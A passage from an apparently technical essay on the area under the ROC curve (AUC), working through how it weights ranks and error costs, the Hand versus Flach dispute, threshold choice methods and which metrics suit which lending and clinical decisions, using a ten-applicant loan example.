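| A minus B | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

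Dividing the sums by ten and adding ½ gives AUCs of 0.80 for A and 0.72 for B. The bottom row shows that B is ahead if the lender makes two or three loans, and A is ahead by the same margin if the lender makes five to eight. AUC gives each column a weight of one tenth, so A's lead in four columns outweighs B's lead in two, even if the lender has funds for only three loans and would do better with B.

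The table also shows why every swap changes AUC by the same amount. Moving a repayer ahead of the defaulter one place above raises only one column, by 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. AUC rises by a tenth of that, which is 0.04, or 1/25.

AUC therefore rests on the assumption that thresholds flagging 1, 50 and 99 percent of cases matter equally in practice. Half of its weight falls on thresholds that flag more than half of the cases.

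Thresholds near the ends of the list have less influence on AUC, even with equal weight, because models have less room to differ there. A lender who makes one loan reaches at most one of the five repayers, so $J_1$ cannot exceed 0.2. For a perfect list, $J_k$ rises by 0.2 with each loan to a peak of 1 at five loans, then falls to 0.2 at nine. This peak always comes where the share flagged equals the base rate.

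This limits the influence of the extremes when the classes are balanced, but it does little to shift weight to the top of the list when positives are rare. With a base rate of 1 percent, the Youden index of a perfect ranking peaks when 1 percent of cases are flagged, then falls linearly to zero when all are flagged. Thresholds that flag more than a tenth of all cases account for about 82 percent of a perfect ranking's AUC advantage over a random one.

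### Equal weights as a statement of ignorance

The usual defence of equal weights is that the person comparing the models doesn't know how they will be used. McDermott and colleagues make this argument for comparisons outside any particular deployment. They reason that without knowing how serious each error will be or where in the list the important cases will fall, nobody has grounds for valuing one correction above another, so all corrections should count equally. They don't extend the argument to uses with known priorities, such as choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

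Hand and Anagnostopoulos reply that a uniform distribution is still "a particular choice". Setting the threshold at the score of a random positive, with every positive equally likely, assumes that the user is as likely to want to catch just one positive as all but one. They call this "a very strong assumption", and add that people make it without realising. Their example is Stoneman Syndrome, a disease that affects about one person in two million. A doctor who has no idea how many people the clinic can examine still knows that it won't be 90 percent of the population.

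The example shows that users are seldom completely ignorant, but the defence also fails for a user who is. That user must first choose a quantity to spread the weight over, and weight spread evenly over one quantity is spread unevenly over another.

If the share of people flagged is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the chance of flagging less than 10 percent is one in ten. But someone who doesn't know whether the clinic will examine one person in a thousand, one in a hundred or one in ten might prefer to spread the weight evenly over the logarithm of the share. Between 0.1 and 100 percent, each tenfold range then gets a third of the weight, so the chance of flagging less than 10 percent is two in three.

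A third possibility is to spread the weight over the cost proportion, which is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false positive plus that of a false negative. A lender with a cost proportion of 0.6 should approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above 60 percent. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm can estimate this chance for each of the ten applicants. It divides Model A's applicants into four groups with repayment rates of 100, 75, 50 and 0 percent, so the lender makes seven loans if the cost proportion is below 0.5, five if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and one if it is higher. For Model B, the estimates are 100 percent for the first three applicants, 33 percent for the next six and 0 percent for the last, so the lender makes nine loans if the cost proportion is below one third and three otherwise.

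The next table averages the Youden indices of the two models under each of these spreads.

| Quantity with an even spread | Weight on making $k$ loans | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | The same for every $k$ | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Logarithm of the number of loans | $\log_{10}\frac{k+1}{k}$: 0.30 for one loan, 0.05 for nine | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Cost proportion | Width of the range of cost proportions that lead to $k$ loans | 0.50 | 0.47 |

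Scores can be compared only within a row. Model A is well ahead in the first row, which uses AUC's weights, behind in the second and slightly ahead in the third. The probabilities in the third row come from the same ten outcomes used in the scoring, so its small gap is weak evidence that model A is better. Baranovski proves that for calibrated probabilities the third average equals the Brier skill score, the fraction by which a forecast's Brier score improves on the score from always predicting the base rate.

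The logarithm treats the two ends of the list differently, whereas an even spread over ranks treats them the same. If the lender looked for defaulters instead of repayers and reversed both lists, AUC would stay the same but the figures in the second row would change. This is a fair reason for someone who doesn't know which end of the list matters to reject the logarithm, but it isn't a reason to prefer AUC to the third row, which has the same symmetry.

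The way the threshold is set can also change which of two models has the lower expected loss on a full set of test data. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare a naive Bayes model, whose AUC is 0.79, with a decision tree, whose AUC is 0.67, and spread the cost proportion evenly between 0 and 1. When they set the score threshold equal to the cost proportion, the tree has the lower expected loss, 0.231 against 0.328 for naive Bayes. When they set the threshold so that the share of cases left unflagged equals the cost proportion, naive Bayes has the lower loss, 0.188 against 0.248 for the tree.

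Poor calibration explains part of that reversal. The naive Bayes model has a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting one half, so a user who treats its scores as true probabilities sets bad thresholds. Recalibration might remove much of the tree's advantage, so this example is weaker evidence about weights than the example of the ten applicants.

Weighting every rank equally is a reasonable convention for researchers who compare methods with no use in mind, and it has the advantage that everyone uses the same weights. But researchers don't have to weight ranks equally just because they don't know the use. Someone who knows even roughly what share of cases a user will flag has a reason to choose other weights.

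### Setting the weights with a function

Statisticians had a general way to weight ranks long before machine-learning researchers began to use AUC. Number the ranks from the bottom, so that the best of $n$ cases has rank $n$, and choose a function $\varphi$ that never decreases. A linear rank statistic adds up the values of $\varphi$ at the positives' ranks:

$$W_\varphi = \sum_{i \in \text{pos}} \varphi\!\left(\frac{\text{rank}_i}{n+1}\right)$$

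Clémençon and Vayatis use statistics of this kind to judge rankings. They call $\varphi$ the score-generating function, though it acts on ranks, not on the model's scores. Moving a positive up one place increases the statistic by the rise in $\varphi$ between the two places. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, every such move adds the same amount, and the statistic orders models as AUC does. If $\varphi$ gets steeper towards the top, moves near the top add more.

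Powers are a simple choice. For the ten applicants, dividing by $n+1$ only changes the scale, so we can add up powers of the ranks themselves. Counting from the bottom, model A's repayers have ranks 10, 8, 7, 6 and 4, and model B's have 10, 9, 8, 4 and 2.

| Function of the rank | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank (same order as AUC) | 35 | 33 |
| Rank squared | 265 | 265 |
| Rank cubed | 2,135 | 2,313 |

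Squaring the ranks ties A and B, and cubing them puts B ahead. For a fixed number of positives and negatives, ordering models by these totals, $W_\varphi$, is the same as ordering them by a weighted average of the Youden indices $J_k$. The weight on $J_k$ is the rise in $\varphi$ from the highest-ranked unflagged case to the lowest-ranked flagged one. With squared ranks, the weight is 10² − 9² = 19 when one loan is flagged and 2² − 1² = 3 when nine are. *On Ranking-based Tests of Independence* (2024) also notes that powers above 1 make the statistic reflect mainly the left end of the ROC curve.

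Clémençon and Vayatis wanted a measure for tasks such as web search, where people rarely look past the first page or two. Their function gives each case in the top group a value equal to its rank, counted from the bottom, and gives all other cases zero. If the top three of ten cases count, the function rises from 0 to 8 at the edge of the top group and by 1 at each place above, so the weights are 8 for flagging three cases and 1 each for flagging two and one. Most of the credit is for getting positives into the top group, and a little is for ordering them well within it.

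They warn against counting wrongly ordered pairs within the top group, which seems simpler. A model could do well on that count by filling the group with cases that are easy to order, whether or not they are the best ones.

Chemists who screen large collections of compounds for possible drugs have a similar need, because they can afford to test only the compounds near the top. *Filtered circular fingerprints improve either prediction or runtime performance while retaining interpretability* lists AUC's equal weighting of every compound in the ranking as a drawback. One alternative is to add up the logarithms of the active compounds' ranks, counted from the top, so that a lower total is better. This gives the weights in the logarithm row of the earlier table. Model A's total is 2.62 in base 10 and model B's is 2.58, so B is again ahead.

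*A statistical framework to evaluate virtual screening* compares AUC with the logarithmic sum on simulated rankings of 1,000 compounds, between 5 and 100 of them active. The first 30 percent of the active compounds were nearer the top, on average, in the rankings that scored significantly better than random on the logarithmic sum than in those that did so on AUC.

The choice of $\varphi$ can reverse the order of two models only if their ROC curves cross, as those of A and B do. If one curve lies on or above the other everywhere, the formula for $W_\varphi$ given by Clémençon and colleagues implies that no non-decreasing $\varphi$ can put the lower curve ahead. They also prove that ranking cases by their true chance of being positive maximises $W_\varphi$ for every non-decreasing $\varphi$.

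## The weight AUC gives to error costs, and the dispute over it

AUC weights all ranks equally, but a lender choosing a threshold usually thinks about how much money a default loses and how much a good customer would have earned. Every sensible threshold is the best one for some balance of those two costs, so weights on thresholds are also weights on costs. In 2009 Hand worked out the weights AUC puts on costs and found that they change from model to model. He concluded that AUC is the wrong measure for choosing between classifiers. Flach and colleagues replied two years later, and the two sides now agree on the mathematics but disagree about what it implies.

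### The cost of a threshold

Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, that every false positive costs the same, and that every false negative costs the same. How far a wrongly flagged case lies above the threshold makes no difference. Hand defends this simplification on the ground that the user usually takes the same action either way. Dividing both costs by their sum makes a false positive cost $c$, the cost proportion, and a false negative cost $1-c$. The average loss per case at threshold $t$ is then

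$$L(c,t) = c\,(1-p)\,\text{FPR}(t) + (1-c)\,p\,\bigl(1-\text{TPR}(t)\bigr)$$

where $p$ is the base rate, and FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates.

Suppose a lender loses \$3,000 on each loan that defaults and forgoes \$1,000 of profit on each repayer turned away. The cost proportion is 3,000/4,000 = 0.75. If the lender approves model A's top five applicants, one of them defaults and one repayer is turned away. The loss is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or \$400 per applicant (0.10 × \$4,000).

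People who don't want to estimate costs often set $c$ to 0.5 or to the base rate $p$. Setting $c$ to 0.5 makes the loss half the error rate. Setting it to $p$ makes the loss $p(1-p)(1-J)$, where $J$ is the Youden index, so the best threshold is the one that maximizes $J$. (Credit scorers call this maximum the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.) Hand objects that people make both choices for convenience, without asking how serious the errors are.

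If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold is easy to find. A case with score $q$ has a chance $q$ of being positive. Flagging it costs $c(1-q)$ on average, and leaving it costs $(1-c)q$. Flagging is cheaper when $q$ is above $c$, so the best threshold is $c$ itself. The lender in the example should approve only applicants with more than a 75 percent chance of repaying. Calculus gives the same answer. If $f$ is the density of all the scores, the slope of the loss is

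$$\frac{dL}{dt} = (t-c)\,f(t)$$

so the loss falls as the threshold rises towards $c$ and grows again beyond it.

### Averaging the loss over costs

Someone comparing models often doesn't know $c$ yet. As Hand and Anagnostopoulos point out, the harm of a misdiagnosis may depend on which treatments a clinic will have, and the risk a lender can accept may depend on future interest rates. One way round this is to give each cost proportion a weight $w(c)$, according to how likely it seems, and average the minimum loss:

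$$\int_0^1 L(c,c)\,w(c)\,dc$$

Hand showed that AUC comes out of this integral if the weights are the model's own score distribution, $w(c) = f(c)$. A cost proportion of 0.3 then counts according to how many cases the model scores near 0.3. Write $f_1$ and $f_0$ for the score densities of positives and negatives. Because the scores are calibrated, a fraction $c$ of the cases with score $c$ are positive, so

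$$c\,f(c) = p\,f_1(c), \qquad (1-c)\,f(c) = (1-p)\,f_0(c)$$

Substituting these into the integral gives

$$p(1-p)\left[\int \text{FPR}(c)\,f_1(c)\,dc + \int \bigl(1-\text{TPR}(c)\bigr)f_0(c)\,dc\right]$$

The integral on the left is the average false positive rate with the threshold at a random positive, and the one on the right is the average share of positives missed with the threshold at a random negative. Both equal $1-\text{AUC}$, so the average minimum loss is

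$$2p(1-p)(1-\text{AUC})$$

Two models tested on the same cases have the same base rate, so the model with the higher AUC has the lower average loss when each model's loss is averaged over its own weighting of error costs.

The steps assume a ROC curve without dents. If the curve has dents, the best thresholds all lie on its convex hull, and the formula uses the area under the hull, as Flach and colleagues note. In the example of ten applicants, model A after recalibration gives one applicant a 100 percent chance of repaying, four a 75 percent chance, two a 50 percent chance and three no chance. The minimum loss is 0.1 at cost proportions of 0.75 and 0.5, and zero at 1 and 0. Weighting these losses by the share of applicants at each score gives 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06. The area under the hull is 0.88, so the formula gives the same result, 2 × 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.06.

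### Different weights for different models

Hand uses the formula to criticize AUC because the weights $f(c)$ come from the model, although the formula seems to justify AUC by making it an average of real losses. How bad it is to miss a cancer compared with alarming a healthy person depends on the disease, the treatment and the patient, not on whether a logistic regression or a decision tree made the mistake.

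Hand gives two ROC curves with the same AUC of 0.75 and works out the weights for each. The first puts about 0.7 of the weight on $c = 0.5$, where the two errors are equally serious, and the second puts none there. With calibrated scores, the first model gives about seven cases in ten an even chance of being positive, and the second gives no case an even chance. A user who trusted AUC to average over likely costs would have to think equal costs probable for the first model and impossible for the second. Hand calls this "absurd" and compares it to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the bare numbers.

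Models X and Z both have an AUC of 0.80, but comparing them this way is flawed because AUC weights error costs differently for each. Model X gives half of the cases an 80 percent chance and half a 20 percent chance, so its weight is split equally between cost proportions of 0.8 and 0.2. Model Z gives 30 percent of the cases a 100 percent chance and the rest a chance of 2/7, so 0.3 of its weight falls on a cost proportion of 1 and 0.7 on 2/7. The table gives each model's average minimum loss under both sets of weights.

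| | Average over X's weights | Average over Z's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Model Z | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The formula gives a loss of 2 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.10 for both models, shown at the top left and bottom right. Comparing the models by AUC amounts to comparing these two figures, so the models come out equal. Within each column, however, the losses differ. Z has the lower loss under X's weights, and X has the lower loss under Z's.

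The pattern doesn't depend on these numbers. For a calibrated score $q$, the better of flagging and not flagging has an expected loss of $\min(q,c) - qc$. Model X's loss on Z's weights is the average of $\min(q_X, q_Z)$ over random pairs of one score from each model, minus $p^2$. Swapping the models doesn't change that average, so the two 0.07s match. The average falls as the mean gap between the paired scores widens. When two calibrated models tie on AUC but distribute their scores differently, this gap is wider on average than the gap between two random scores from the same model, so each model has a lower loss on the other's weights than on its own.

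AUC is also the average true positive rate when every false positive rate is equally likely, a description that uses the same weights for every model. Hand admits that, except in special, artificial cases, fixing the weights on false positive rates makes the weights on costs vary between models, and vice versa. His alternative, the H-measure, fixes the weights on costs in advance, because he regards costs as part of the problem and the false positive rate as the user's choice.

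Hilden (1991) had already criticized AUC in *The Area under the ROC Curve and Its Competitors*, calling it an inconsistent criterion for diagnostic tests because tests with indistinguishable effects on patients can have different areas. His complaint is slightly different, but it also arises because the area doesn't reflect the consequences of decisions. Hand and Anagnostopoulos credit him with first seeing that AUC was unsuitable, and say they didn't know his work in 2009. Hand repeated the cost argument for medical readers in *Evaluating diagnostic tests*, objecting that AUC fails to balance the different kinds of misdiagnosis.

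### The argument without costs

A defender of AUC could reject the cost model, since many users never assign costs to their errors. In 2013 Hand and Anagnostopoulos therefore restated the argument against AUC without using costs. They estimated that more than 6,000 papers a year were using AUC to judge classifiers.

They start with a user who flags every case whose chance of being positive exceeds some probability $t$. If the user hasn't settled on $t$, a sensible summary is the proportion of cases classified correctly, averaged over the values $t$ might take. Those values should be the same for every model, so the thresholds a hospital expects to use shouldn't depend on whether it buys a logistic regression or a random forest. But AUC is a linear function of average accuracy only when the threshold has the distribution of the model's own scores. That means thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 for model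 X, and 2/7 and 1 for model Z.

This version of the objection makes fewer assumptions, but it still assumes that the user sets thresholds on a probability scale. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that the objection disappears when the user must flag a fixed share of cases, for example because a clinic has limited appointments. The probability threshold that flags this share should then differ between models. They call AUC coherent for this purpose but "inappropriate", because it treats every share as equally likely.

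### Drawing the cost and the threshold separately

Flach and colleagues accept the derivation but reject its premise that the user always picks the best threshold for the cost. They point out that many users know nothing about ROC curves or convex hulls, and that the best threshold on the validation data may not be the best on new cases. They call a measure that assumes perfect thresholds "overly optimistic".

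They average over two things separately. The cost proportion is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The threshold is the score of a case picked at random from the test set, whatever the cost turns out to be. Since $c$ averages ½, the expected loss at any given threshold is half the error rate:

$$\tfrac12\left[(1-p)\,\text{FPR}(t) + p\,\bigl(1-\text{TPR}(t)\bigr)\right]$$

Putting in the average rates already found for thresholds at a random positive and at a random negative, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$, gives an expected loss of

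$$p(1-p)(1-\text{AUC}) + \frac{p^2 + (1-p)^2}{4}$$

The loss is again linear in AUC, and every model faces the same uniform costs and has its threshold set by the same procedure. For the ten applicants, the expected loss is 0.175 with model A and 0.195 with model B.

The thresholds in this derivation have the same distribution as in Hand's, but Hand pairs each threshold with the cost proportion for which it is best, while Flach and colleagues draw the cost independently. The resulting mismatch between threshold and cost increases the loss. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.125, compared with zero under the best thresholds. AUC also has half as much influence on the result, because its coefficient is $p(1-p)$ instead of $2p(1-p)$.

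### Threshold choice methods

The disagreement is about how people use a cost to set a threshold. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri went on to study that step in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (2012), where they call any rule for setting the threshold a threshold choice method. They argue that a model's expected loss is undefined until someone specifies both a distribution of costs and a threshold choice method.

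With uniformly distributed costs, each of the common methods leads to a familiar measure. The table gives the expected losses in the units used so far. (The paper lets the two costs add up to 2, so its figures are twice as large.)

| How the user sets the threshold | Measure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every cost | Error rate | Half the error rate |
| Random number between 0 and 1 | Mean absolute error of the probabilities | Half the mean absolute error |
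| Score equal to $c$ | Brier score | Half the Brier score |
| Random share of cases flagged | AUC | $p(1-p)(\tfrac12-\text{AUC}) + \tfrac14$ |
| Share left unflagged equal to $c$ | AUC | $p(1-p)(\tfrac12-\text{AUC}) + \tfrac16$ |
| Best threshold for each $c$ | Refinement loss of the convex hull | Half the refinement loss |

The row for a random share is the 2011 result in another form, because a threshold at a random case flags a random share.

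The row below it matters more to the dispute, because there the user does respond to costs. When false positives are expensive, $c$ is high and the user leaves most cases unflagged. To derive the loss, note that the share flagged is $(1-p)\text{FPR} + p\,\text{TPR} = 1-c$. Using this to eliminate the true positive rate turns the loss at cost $c$ into

$$(1-p)\,\text{FPR} + (1-c)\bigl(c-(1-p)\bigr)$$

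If $c$ is uniformly distributed, the share of cases flagged is too. The false positive rate therefore averages $p(1-\text{AUC}) + (1-p)/2$, as it does when the threshold is set at the score of a randomly chosen case. The other term averages $\tfrac16 - (1-p)/2$, and the two averages add up to the entry in the table. Knowing the cost lowers the expected loss by 1/12, regardless of how good the model is.

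Hernández-Orallo and colleagues see these results as a revival of AUC. They report that many machine-learning researchers believe the measure is fundamentally flawed, and they call this a misreading of Hand, whose objection applies only to users who choose the best threshold for each cost. They also warn that uniform costs may be unrealistic in many situations.

The naive Bayes model and the decision tree also swap ranks between two other ways of choosing the threshold. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every cost, the loss in the paper's units was 0.510 for naive Bayes and 0.375 for the tree. With the best threshold for each cost, it was 0.095 for naive Bayes and 0.209 for the tree. These last two losses are best-case figures that a user is unlikely to reach, because the thresholds were chosen using the test outcomes.

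Using the cost proportion to set the share of cases to flag is a crude rule even if the probabilities are good. *Technical Note* (2011) describes a perfectly calibrated classifier for which the best decision changes once the cost proportion reaches 0.25, but a user who follows the rule does not make that change until 4/11, or about 0.36. The rule can also lead to poor decisions when the ranking is perfect. With equal classes and a cost proportion of 0.9, the user flags the top tenth of the cases and misses four fifths of the positives, though flagging the top half would produce no errors.

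### Why draw the threshold at random?

Hand and Anagnostopoulos call the 2011 result correct and then ask why anyone would behave that way. If the threshold is independent of the cost, the expected loss at threshold $t$ is

$$\text{E}[c]\,(1-p)\,\text{FPR}(t) + (1-\text{E}[c])\,p\,\bigl(1-\text{TPR}(t)\bigr)$$

where $\text{E}[c]$ is the average cost proportion. The rest of the cost distribution drops out, so the user might as well treat every error as having its average cost. There is then a single best threshold, which is $\text{E}[c]$ if the scores are calibrated. Drawing the threshold at random can only do worse, or at best equally well.

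The figures are the expected losses per applicant when four of the methods are applied to the ten applicants and the costs are uniform.

| How the lender sets the threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a random applicant | 0.175 | 0.195 |
| One threshold, best for the average cost | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Share refused equal to $c$ | 0.092 | 0.112 |
| Best threshold for each $c$ | 0.063 | 0.067 |

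A lender who must commit to one threshold would approve five or seven applicants with model A, or three with model B. With each of these choices, two of the ten decisions are wrong and the expected loss is 0.10, so the models tie. Model A's advantage in the top row comes entirely from thresholds that this lender would never use. The bottom row makes both models look better than they are, because its thresholds were chosen using the same ten outcomes used to score the models.

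The rejoinder is a convincing argument that careful users don't choose thresholds at random. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues partly concede this. They present the random-share method as a worst case, which assumes the user will have no information about costs even when the model is in use. They also mention in passing that a user with a fixed threshold could set it at the average cost.

The rejoinder doesn't apply to the method that sets the share from the cost, because that method's threshold depends on $c$. Its loss is lower than a single threshold's for model A (0.092 against 0.100) but higher for model B (0.112 against 0.100). So AUC can describe the losses of someone who uses cost information, but only if they use it in this particular and often wasteful way.

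### Two readings of the same number

Baranovski shows that whether AUC applies the same weights to every model depends on whether those weights are expressed over shares of applicants approved or over levels of risk. AUC gives equal weight to approving the top tenth of applicants, the top two tenths and so on, whatever the model. But if a lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying exceeds some threshold, that threshold corresponds to different shares under different models. A threshold of 90 percent may approve the top 60 percent of applicants with one model and the top 40 percent with another. Equal weights on shares therefore become unequal weights on risk, and these differ from model to model.

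For example, each applicant carries a tenth of the weight under both model A and model B, but with recalibrated scores that weight falls on different cost proportions for each model.

| Cost proportion | Weight with model A | Weight with model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Baranovski also considers the decision to make exactly three loans. A lender with equal error costs would do this under model B, because the top three applicants all repay. Under model A, no lender trying to minimise losses would stop at three, because the fourth applicant repays as well. AUC gives the three-loan decision the same weight under both models, so the lenders it averages over differ between them.

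Neither side disputes this arithmetic. Flach and colleagues call AUC "undoubtedly model-independent" when it is read as the chance that a random positive outranks a random negative, and Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that AUC is a valid measure of separation. They disagree about which way of setting thresholds is worth averaging over. Hand has the better case for a user who will know the costs and can trust the probabilities. That user's threshold is $c$, and a difference in AUC between two models mixes a difference in their performance with a difference in the weights AUC gives to costs. His case is weaker if the scores are badly calibrated and there is too little data to repair them, because the user then can't find the best threshold for each cost. It doesn't apply to a clinic or a bank that works down a ranked list until its staff run out of time. They need no cost proportion, and what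 matters is how likely they are to stop at each point on the list.

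## Checking whether equal rank weights fit the decision

Before choosing a model, a lender, a clinic or a prison service can check whether AUC's weights resemble its own. The first three steps need only knowledge of the job, and the last needs the models' ranked lists for some test cases.

1. Write down who acts on the score and what they do with a flagged case.
2. Write down whether they decide each case on its own or whether cases compete for a fixed number of places.
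3. Write down the thresholds, or the shares flagged, that could plausibly occur.
4. Set that range beside AUC's weights, which are equal for every share from 0 to 100 percent.

Step 1 often identifies several thresholds instead of one. Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, note that many models only advise a person who makes the decision, and that an organisation may offer several interventions with different costs and benefits. A school might tutor many pupils but offer summer school places to only a few.

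For step 2, Hand and Anagnostopoulos offer a test. Suppose a patient has a 91 percent chance of disease and the clinic's threshold is 90 percent. If the clinic decides case by case, it treats this patient regardless of the other patients' scores. If it can treat only a fixed share of patients, this one may go untreated because too many others have higher chances.

Cases compete for a limited budget only when more of them are worth acting on than the budget can cover. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that measures of the top K cases make sense only if more than K people would benefit from being flagged. Suppose a lender has money for eight loans, but a loan is worth making only if the chance of repayment is at least 60 percent. After recalibration, only five of model A's ten applicants (1011101000) reach 60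 percent, so the lender makes five loans and the budget has no effect.

If experts disagree about the threshold in step 3, the thresholds they propose give the range. For example, doctors can prescribe tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer. Flores and colleagues cite three risk thresholds for doing so: a historical standard of 1.66 percent, a commonly quoted 2 percent, and the 3 percent that the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends. The plausible range is therefore 1.66 to 3 percent. Among the four models they compared, the one with the lowest average loss in that range had an AUC of 0.591, below the highest AUC of 0.606.

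The calculation in step 4 depends on the answer to step 2. If cases compete for places, the weight AUC gives to the plausible range is the range's width. For a clinic that expects to examine between 2 and 10 percent of its patients, that weight is 8 percent. If the user decides case by case, the weight is the share of cases whose calibrated chance falls inside the range, and it can differ between models. For a lender whose threshold lies between 60 and 80 percent, the weight is 40 percent with model A, which gives four of the ten applicants a 75 percent chance, and zero with model B (1110001010).

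AUC may still pick the right model when it gives little weight to the range that matters, because the model with the better ranking overall may also be better inside that range. A user whose cases compete for places can check by splitting the AUC gap between two models into the part from inside the range and the part from outside it. A's AUC is 0.08 higher than B's. For a lender who will make two or three loans, those two loan counts contribute −0.08 to the gap and all other counts contribute +0.16, so A's higher AUC comes entirely from numbers of loans that this lender will never make.

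### Which measures suit which decisions

Flores and colleagues match measures to decisions by asking whether the user decides cases independently or has a quota, and whether the threshold is known when the user chooses the model.

| | Independent decisions | Quota (top K cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or quota uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUC, area under the precision-recall curve |
| Threshold or quota known | Net benefit, accuracy | Precision among the top K, recall among the top K |

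Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Net benefit credits true positives and subtracts false positives at a rate set by the threshold. Accuracy ranks models in the same order as net benefit when the two kinds of error are equally harmful, which Flores and colleagues consider rare in practice.

The choice of measure hardly matters in the bottom right cell. If the user flags K cases and T of them are positive, precision is T/K, recall is T divided by the number of positives, and the number of false positives is K − T. Only T differs between models, so precision, recall and expected loss all put two models in the same order, however the two kinds of error are weighted.

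AUC's place in the top right cell means that it spreads its weight over the share of cases flagged, which is the right quantity for quotas. The even spread may still be wrong. The area under the precision-recall curve is in the same cell but spreads its weight differently, so a user with an uncertain quota still needs the range from step 3.

Flores and colleagues believe most real decisions belong at the top left, where AUC does not appear. To see which metrics researchers report, they had the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among the papers with two-class classifiers, 55.8 percent at ICML and 61.3 percent at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 78.8 percent reported AUC and 33.6 percent accuracy. Fewer than 15 percent of papers used the Brier score or log loss.

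These counts are probably about right, because a named metric is easy to find in a paper and the researchers checked a handful of papers by hand. The evidence that the metrics suited the decisions poorly is weaker. A second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged that the decisions in the papers were overwhelmingly independent, but Flores and colleagues left that result out of their summary because the judgement needed more complex reasoning. Many machine-learning papers also aren't about a particular decision, and the table is little help for those.

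### Decisions that suit AUC

Equal rank weights can fit when a clinic or a bank's fraud team has limited staff and must flag a fixed share of cases but does not yet know the share. Hand and Anagnostopoulos exempt this case from their criticism of AUC. If the share is already known, they recommend counting errors at that share instead. The equal weights fit only if every share is about equally likely, which could be true of inspectors who check a town's buildings after an earthquake, starting with those most likely to be damaged, and who may have to stop at any moment.

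AUC also suits a user who will handle every case but wants to handle the positives early. Suppose a radiologist reads all the day's scans and a model only sets the order. AUC determines the average rank of the positives, so with 10 diseased scans among 100, the average position of those scans is 14.5 if AUC is 0.9, 23.5 if it is 0.8, and 50.5 if the order is random. At six minutes a scan, raising AUC from 0.8 to 0.9 shortens the average wait for these patients by 54 minutes. The calculation uses no threshold, and the equal weights are right as long as each minute of delay does the same harm.

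AUC also fits well when a task presents one positive and one negative together, and Baker and colleagues stress this reading of it. An auction house faces such a task when it owns two versions of a painting and knows that exactly one is authentic. AUC matches the task exactly only if the pair is drawn at random. A forger copies the original closely, so telling these two paintings apart is harder than telling a random original from a random fake, and an AUC measured on random pairs would overstate accuracy on this task.

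The remaining case is comparing methods without a specific use in mind. Flores and colleagues trace AUC's spread in machine learning to a time when popular methods such as naive Bayes and support vector machines produced badly miscalibrated scores, so developers found it useful to report ranking performance alone. Recalibration is now routine, which weakens that reason for using AUC.

Baker and colleagues also argue that AUC makes results on different data sets easier to compare. They cite an experiment by Jeni and colleagues in which classifiers that performed identically got very different accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall) as the class balance changed, while AUC stayed the same. But Baker and colleagues go too far in calling AUC values "universal between data sets", because one data set may have easier negatives than another, as in the healthy volunteers example.

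### Decisions that don't suit AUC

*Forks Over Knives* (2020), a study of risk tools in criminal justice, limits AUC to users who want to rank cases accurately by risk. That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a user may need an accurate ranking of only part of the list.

A lender with funds for three loans needs only $J_3$, the Youden index at three loans. It is 0.2 for model A and 0.6 for model B, though A has the higher AUC. Baranovski explains that A gains its AUC advantage near the bottom of the list, where the lender makes no decisions. If a default loses \$3,000 and a repaid loan earns \$1,000, the three loans lose \$1,000 with model A and earn \$3,000 with model B.

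AUC is also misleading for a lender with the same costs and no limit on funds. This lender should approve applicants with more than a 75 percent chance of repaying. With model B, its best choice is to approve the top three, which turns away two repayers and costs \$200 per applicant on average. The best choice with model A costs \$400 per applicant. Both figures are optimistic because the thresholds come from the same ten outcomes. B has the lower loss whenever a default costs more than a lost customer, and A has the lower loss whenever a default costs less. A lender can therefore choose B without knowing the exact costs, as long as it knows that defaults are the worse mistake.

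Equal rank weights fit worst for rare diseases. A country of ten million people has about five patients with Stoneman Syndrome, yet a tenth of AUC's weight falls on thresholds that would require examining more than nine million people. Suppose specialists can examine 1,000 people. One model ranks all five patients between 900th and 1,000th, and another ranks them between 1,900th and 2,000th. The specialists would find all five patients with the first model and none with the second, but the AUCs are 0.9999 and 0.9998, which both round to 1.000.

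### Rates that depend on an unknown outcome

The economist Charles Manski has a more basic objection, which applies to the whole ROC curve. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), he writes that he knows of no use of the curve that "coherently informs clinical decisions". A doctor sees the score and wants to know whether the person is sick, but the true and false positive rates are conditional on whether the person is sick.

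The usual reply is that these rates, combined with the base rate and the costs of the two errors, determine the expected loss at every threshold. The reply is correct, and it can be taken further. Lowering the threshold slightly adds some true positives and some false positives, in a ratio given by the slope of the ROC curve. The change reduces the loss as long as

$$\text{slope} > \frac{c\,(1-p)}{(1-c)\,p}$$

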